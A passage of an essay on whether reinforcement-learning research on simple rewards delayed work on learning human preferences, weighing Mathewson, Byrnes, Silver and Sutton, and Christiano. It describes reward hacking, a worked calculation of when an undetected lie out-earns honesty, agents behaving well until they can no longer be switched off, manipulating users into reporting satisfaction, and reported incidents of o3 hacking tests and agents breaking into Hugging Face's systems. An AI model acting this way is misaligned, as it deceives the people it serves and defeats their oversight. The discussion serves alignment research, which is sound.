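The researchers made hacking more likely than normal by supplying the information and choosing weak environments, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training has this effect. It does show that a model can carry bad habits, as well as any improvement in its reasoning, from checked tasks into unchecked ones, and that a model with these habits may still behave well in conversation.

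## Does research on simple rewards delay work on human preferences?

Mathewson says that it does. Toy problems, he writes, "actively delay and distract from addressing the hard problem of satisfying human preferences". He offers no measurement of the delay, and the charge depends on three separate claims:

- The people who worked on simple rewards could have worked on human preferences instead.
- Work on preferences had reached a stage where more people would have sped it up.
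- Results on simple rewards do not carry over to preferences. If they do, research on simple rewards may have brought the harder work forward.

### Mathewson's case for urgency

Mathewson calls the reward problem "critical to address immediately" for anyone who wants to use reinforcement learning in the real world, especially on problems that people do not know how to solve. His reason is that designing rewards takes so much human work. GT Sophy's developers rewrote one reward function many times and gave it different weights for different tracks. A household robot that needed that much work for each of a thousand chores would be impractical to build.

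Mathewson borrows Sutton's argument from the 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that building human ideas about thinking into AI does not work in the long run. He wants to apply the lesson to rewards, so that people stop writing them by hand. He still expects rewards to come from people, and proposes collecting very large sets of human judgements and training reward models on them. He admits that this is difficult because people disagree with one another and sometimes with their own judgements from the day before.

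This is a good argument that the reward problem matters, but it does not show that research on simple rewards has delayed work on that problem, since a field can neglect an important problem for other reasons.

### Would the effort have gone to preferences?

Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make future reinforcement learning agents safe, agrees with Mathewson about the imbalance. He says in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025) that a 300-page reinforcement learning textbook will probably have a few paragraphs on what the reward function should be, with the rest on how to maximise it. He sees the same pattern in neuroscience, where researchers interested in AI study how the brain learns from its rewards but almost entirely ignore the brain regions that he thinks produce them.

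Byrnes and Mathewson are giving impressions, and neither counts papers, people or money. The standard textbook, by Sutton and Barto, only partly fits the description. It calls the design of a reward signal a critical part of any application, but the passage Mathewson quotes on how to design one is on page 469. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) chart how much of the field's effort went into reinforcement learning over the years, but they label the chart a sketch, and it does not separate work on rewards from work on algorithms.

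Even a precise count would not show that researchers could have switched to work on human preferences. A student can train an agent on Cart Pole with a laptop and get a score within minutes, while the organisers of the BASALT competition expected to spend about $100 on human judges for each submission. Without games and simulators, some researchers would probably have chosen another problem with a clear score, such as image recognition.

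Some researchers have moved from simple rewards to human preferences. John Schulman, the first author of the PPO paper, later worked on InstructGPT and on the study of reward model overoptimisation. Shane Legg, who had proposed a measure of universal intelligence with Hutter, co-wrote the 2017 paper on learning from human comparisons. According to Silver and Sutton, the field as a whole largely discarded learning from experience when language models trained on human data proved more general. Byrnes estimates that more than 90% of researchers working on the safety of highly capable AI now focus on language models.

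So at least some of the effort could move to human preferences. But most of it moved after language models started to work, which suggests that researchers were following results. Those who switched early brought skills they had learned on benchmarks. If Schulman had spent 2017 on reward models, someone else would have had to develop PPO, or OpenAI would have had to use another algorithm.

### What was preference learning waiting for?

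Learning a reward from people is older than the methods now in use. In 2009, W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone published TAMER, in which a person watches an agent and signals approval or disapproval as it acts. The agent learns to predict these signals and chooses the actions it predicts the person will most approve of. By 2012, research groups led by Johannes Fürnkranz and Riad Akrour had published methods that learned from comparisons between an agent's attempts.

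| Year | Work | What people provided | What learned from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | TAMER | Approval or disapproval during the task | Agents for small tasks such as Tetris |
| 2012 | Fürnkranz's and Akrour's groups | Comparisons of attempts | Agents for small control problems |
| 2017 | Christiano and colleagues | Comparisons of short clips | Neural networks for Atari and simulated robots |
| 2019 | Ziegler and colleagues | Choices between texts | GPT-2 |
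| 2022 | InstructGPT | Demonstrations and rankings | GPT-3 |

Christiano's team trained its agents for the 2017 paper with algorithms that researchers had developed on benchmark rewards: TRPO, published in 2015, and A2C, a version of an algorithm from 2016. Akrour's methods had relied on features chosen by hand, and the 2017 system did without them because it could use deep reinforcement learning. A lack of attention to preferences could therefore explain a year or two of the eight-year gap between TAMER and the 2017 paper, but probably not most of it, unless people working on preferences would have invented similar algorithms sooner.

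Human labour was not the main obstacle either, since 700 comparisons took less than an hour.

Research on human preferences for language needed a model that could write coherently, because a person can't usefully compare two summaries if both are gibberish. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, and Ziegler's paper on training it with human preferences appeared seven months later, which is very little time for a new research project. Nearly two years passed between GPT-3 and InstructGPT. Neglect is more plausible there, though OpenAI's researchers spent part of that time training models to summarise from human feedback.

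Computing power mattered mainly for training the base model. OpenAI reported that training the largest InstructGPT model on preferences took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3 itself. The preference step therefore added less than 2%, so anyone who could afford to train GPT-3 could also afford this step.

Given this history, a long delay before 2019 seems unlikely. A delay is more plausible in later years, because good optimisers and capable base models now exist and the reward model is often the weak part. In the 2022 BASALT competition, for example, teams had a pretrained Minecraft model, but those that learned a reward from preferences still scored below simple imitation. More people working on reward learning could have helped there. Extra effort would therefore have been easier to use in 2024, when Mathewson wrote, than in 2009.

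### How a better optimiser helps

Leike and colleagues expect better agents to improve a system with a learned reward, since the agent and the reward model are separate. Better agents would also help the people giving feedback, because the reinforcement learning algorithm handles credit assignment for them. Suppose an assistant takes 50 steps to arrange a trip. If the algorithm is capable, the user only has to say whether the trip was suitable, but a weak algorithm might require the user to rate every step and know which ones were sensible.

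An agent could also help people judge other agents. In Leike and colleagues' recursive reward modelling, a user first trains an agent on tasks that are easy to evaluate. That agent then helps the user evaluate a second agent on harder tasks, and so on. For instance, an agent trained to find errors in programs could help someone who can't read code judge a new program. If this works, better optimisers will improve both the feedback and the agent that learns from it.

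The plan assumes that a reward model can learn what users intend accurately enough, and Leike and colleagues say that success is not guaranteed. They also note that more capable agents may be better at avoiding dangerous situations but are more likely to behave in surprising, unintended ways. A more capable agent can therefore need a more accurate reward model.

Gao's experiments on overoptimisation suggest that with a fixed reward model, a better optimiser helps at first and later does harm. In 2017, when agents could barely learn Atari games from comparisons, better algorithms contributed to preference learning. Once an optimiser can find the flaws in a reward model, a stronger optimiser does not help until someone improves the reward.

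How much of benchmark research has been useful so far? The policy gradient and the engineering around it carried over to language models, as PPO's history shows. But Silver and Sutton, who have spent their careers on reinforcement learning, describe how much did not. They say RLHF often bypassed the field's core ideas:

| Idea from reinforcement learning | Why RLHF needed it less |
|---|---|
| Value functions, which estimate future reward | Human experts judged the result instead |
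| Exploration | The model had already learned good behaviour from human data |
| World models, which predict the effects of actions | The model reasoned in human terms |

They also concede that agents from what they call the era of simulation "did not leap the gap" to open-ended problems with many, apparently ill-defined rewards. Mathewson makes a similar complaint, but they are describing trained agents, and he is also worried about the algorithms.

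If they are right, much of the research on simple rewards did little for preference learning in its first years, though it may help later. Silver and Sutton expect value functions, exploration and world models to matter again when agents work for months at a time, because people can't judge every step and human data offers fewer examples to follow. This is a forecast, so it would be unfair to count it as a benefit already.

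### Starting with easy problems

Mathewson reports that people often answer his criticism by saying researchers should first study questions in isolation, with rewards that are easy to write and understand. The history of preference learning supports this reply, since Christiano's and Ziegler's teams both tried their methods on known rewards, where they could tell whether the methods had worked.

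Mathewson objects that this attitude encourages people to solve kinds of reward function that are very unlikely to appear in the real world. His objection applies less to Christiano and Ziegler, who each used a known reward to prepare for a test with people and ran that test in the same paper. It applies more to researchers comparing general algorithms, who have mostly kept to known rewards. They tested on 57 Atari games in 2016 and were still using Atari to search for learning rules in 2025. The algorithms had improved enormously by then, but the rewards were no closer to human judgement.

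Mathewson has heard another defence, based on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. It holds that nobody asks researchers in that field where their labels come from. He answers that people do ask, and that publishing a description of how a dataset was made has become normal. Others have told him that designing rewards is not their problem, and he asks whose problem it is. His question also exposes a weakness in the division of labour that Leike and colleagues propose, which only works if enough people choose to work on rewards.

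### Rewarding honesty, or rewarding not being caught

Byrnes thinks moving everyone from Atari to RLHF would not be enough. He expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) to come from reinforcement learning agents. He describes AGI as AI that can do things like found and run a company, and he thinks nobody knows a safe reward function for it.

Byrnes points out that a reward function is a tiny part of an agent's code with an enormous effect. AlphaZero, DeepMind's board game program, learned from +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Swapping the two numbers would make the same algorithm extremely good at losing. This is an extreme case of universality, which does not reassure Byrnes because an algorithm that can learn from any reward will also learn from a bad one.

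His main example is honesty. A designer might want to punish an AI system for lying, but a reward function can only penalise lies that are detected. "Negative reward for lying" is therefore the same reward function as "negative reward for getting caught lying", although only the first sounds like a good idea.

Suppose a system gets 3 points if a user believes its lie, −10 if a checker catches it, and 0 for honesty. If the checker catches half of all lies, lying earns 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 10 = −3.5 on average, which is worse than honesty. If the system finds a kind of lie that the checker catches only 10% of the time, lying earns 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 10 = 1.7, which is better than honesty. With a penalty of 100 instead of 10, lying beats honesty only if the checker catches fewer than about 3% of lies. A heavier penalty makes lying rarer, but it also increases the advantage of a well-hidden lie over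 a clumsy one.

In his companion guide, *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on what an observer could see, meaning the agent's actions and the state of the world. He says almost every reward function in the literature on reinforcement learning and language models is of this kind. Game scores, unit tests and reward models that rate answers all fit the description. A reward for curiosity is an exception because it depends on the agent's own predictions.

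Mathewson wants more and better data on what people prefer, but Byrnes thinks that a reward based on people's judgements of visible behaviour will still teach a capable enough agent to hide what people would dislike. If he is right, work on simple rewards and work on ordinary preference learning have both drawn attention away from the kind of reward that is needed.

Byrnes looks to human psychology for an alternative. People often feel proud of doing something admirable even when nobody is watching, because they imagine how their friends would react. He suspects that the brain's reward system responds partly to what a person is thinking. An AI version would need a way to read the agent's internal states, and the agent might learn to fool that method too. Byrnes has hypotheses about how the human system works but says he has no solution for AI.

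His argument is about future agents that learn nearly all their behaviour from rewards. He thinks today's language models get most of theirs from human text, which makes their friendliness more trustworthy. Still, o3 hacked METR's tests even though it could say afterwards that users would not have wanted this, so the problem already exists in real systems.

A commenter on Byrnes's post extended the complaint to language models, saying that most alignment research on them examines a few existing training methods and seldom tries different reward functions to see what happens. The comment overlooks research on rubrics and on reward formulas written by language models, which does vary the reward. But those studies mostly aimed for better answers or higher scores, and did not test what would make a model honest when nobody can check.

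### Measured signals, adjusted by the user

Silver and Sutton have a different complaint about preference learning. In RLHF, an expert usually judges an answer before anyone has seen its consequences. An agent trained this way can't discover a strategy that is better than the expert realises, because the expert will mark it down. They want agents to learn from "grounded" rewards, measurements of what happened, such as exam results, blood pressure or the strength of a new material. A person's report can also count if it describes a consequence, such as whether a cake they ate was tasty, rather than a guess based on the recipe.

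Silver had argued in *Reward is enough* that maximising a single reward could produce general intelligence. He and Sutton still mention this argument, but they accept that an agent pursuing one fixed signal does not appear to be something people could direct towards whatever they want. Their answer is a reward that adapts to the user, in three steps:

1. A neural network turns the user's goal into a reward by selecting and combining measured signals. For "improve my fitness", it might use heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken.
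2. The agent learns to maximise this reward.
3. The user says how satisfied they are, and this feedback adjusts the network.

For example, suppose the reward for each day starts as the number of steps in thousands plus the hours of sleep. A plan with 12,000 steps and 6 hours of sleep scores 18, while one with 8,000 steps and 8 hours scores 16, so the agent recommends the first. When the user complains of exhaustion, the network triples the weight on sleep. The scores become 12 + 18 = 30 and 8 + 24 = 32, so the agent switches to the second plan. A few complaints can therefore change what the agent learns from thousands of measurements.

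Satinder Singh and his co-authors described the same structure in 2009, in which one process chooses the reward and another learns from it. If this structure worked for real users, research on optimisers and research on preferences would depend on each other, and neither would delay the other. Silver and Sutton present the idea as a sketch of one possible approach and report no experiment. They say that gradual correction could fix many badly chosen rewards, but that nothing guarantees perfect alignment.

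In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Byrnes replied that a very capable agent could raise the step count by forcing the user to exercise or by attaching the step counter to a paint shaker. Changing the weights does not help if every available combination of signals has a dangerous loophole. Adding the user's satisfaction to the reward does not help either, because the agent could then increase its reward by pressuring or manipulating the user into reporting satisfaction. Byrnes acknowledges that the proposal is vague and that he may have misread how its parts fit together.

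Byrnes also explains why researchers can succeed for years without solving this. If an agent they train does something unwanted, they switch it off and change the reward. For example, OpenAI could have fixed the CoastRunners agent by rewarding it for passing points along the course. This method fails once an agent can predict that people will switch it off, because it can then behave well until they no longer can. Until then, he expects increasingly impressive demonstrations, so good results on simple rewards would hide the lack of progress.

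### The replies to Byrnes

One of the three main objections from commenters on the post was that reward hacking would also hold back capabilities. An AI that does research but writes convincing papers with false results is useless, so companies would have to solve reward hacking before they could build very powerful systems. On this view, work on optimisers leads to work on rewards whether or not anyone plans it.

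Byrnes answered that companies could get by with a crude reward. They could tell an agent to earn a billion dollars, and they would press a reward button only when the money was in the bank and they had checked how it got there. That might be enough for a profitable product, but it would not be enough for alignment research, because people can be persuaded by wrong arguments and may never find out. His correspondent thought that checking a solution is usually much easier than finding one, and said his own view depended on this more than on any other point.

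Events since that discussion in April 2025 have given Byrnes some support. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to find out how a test was scored. The agents were obviously capable, even though getting their reward right was difficult. But this was one incident in cybersecurity, where a computer can check many results, and it does not show whether the same would be true in science or management.

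A second commenter suggested that someone sympathetic to Silver might respond that alignment may be a normal engineering problem, and that researchers will be able to keep improving their methods before AI can do irreversible damage. This would justify putting most of the effort into capability first. Byrnes replied that nobody knows whether the problem has a practical solution until someone finds one. The disagreement is mostly about how much warning people will get, and results from today's benchmarks can't settle that.

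The third objection was that human feedback would deal with Byrnes's examples. An agent in training is too weak to force anyone to exercise, the argument went, so every attempt would bring complaints and it would learn that users dislike being forced. Byrnes compared this to saying that a chess program learns early to protect its queen and so will never discover a good queen sacrifice. He argued that strong agents revise early lessons when they find that breaking them earns more reward. The comparison is fair for an agent that keeps learning and exploring, but weaker for one whose training stops before release, since that agent receives no reward for trying the forbidden strategy.

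### The opposite worry: preference learning speeds up AI

All of this assumes that faster progress on human preferences would be good. Some people concerned about AI safety have argued that RLHF did harm by making language models more useful, which attracted more investment in AI. Silver and Sutton support part of this argument when they credit RLHF and related methods with "driving rapid progress in AI capabilities", though they don't mean it as a criticism.

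Byrnes thinks language models get most of their abilities from pretraining, and he mentions a common belief that RLHF makes them less intelligent. The two views are compatible if RLHF makes existing abilities easier to use. People preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size. The smaller model surely did not contain more knowledge, but it was better at following instructions, which customers pay for.

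Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on human comparisons, defended it in a 2023 essay, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that researchers can make little progress on harder alignment problems until they have tried the basic solution. He also thought the work had little effect on the pace of AI, because companies would have found other ways to make models useful and would have adopted RLHF eventually. Holding it back might have hidden what models could already do and led to a more sudden jump later.

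Critics point to ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained with RLHF and released in November 2022. It brought a lot of money and competition into the field, and a model that people found harder to use might not have. It is hard to say how much of this was due to RLHF, because OpenAI could have trained a chatbot on demonstrations alone, and Christiano believed this would have worked nearly as well.

Leike and colleagues partly intended the commercial benefit. They wanted aligned agents to cost no more and perform no worse than others, so that nobody would have a reason to build unaligned ones. A method that meets this aim will also make AI more profitable. If the critics are right about the effect, any delay that work on Atari and simulated robots caused may have given people more time to prepare. That would be an argument for delaying work that makes models more appealing to customers. It would apply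 much less to research on when reward models fail, which does little to sell a product and which someone needs to do before relying on a reward model.
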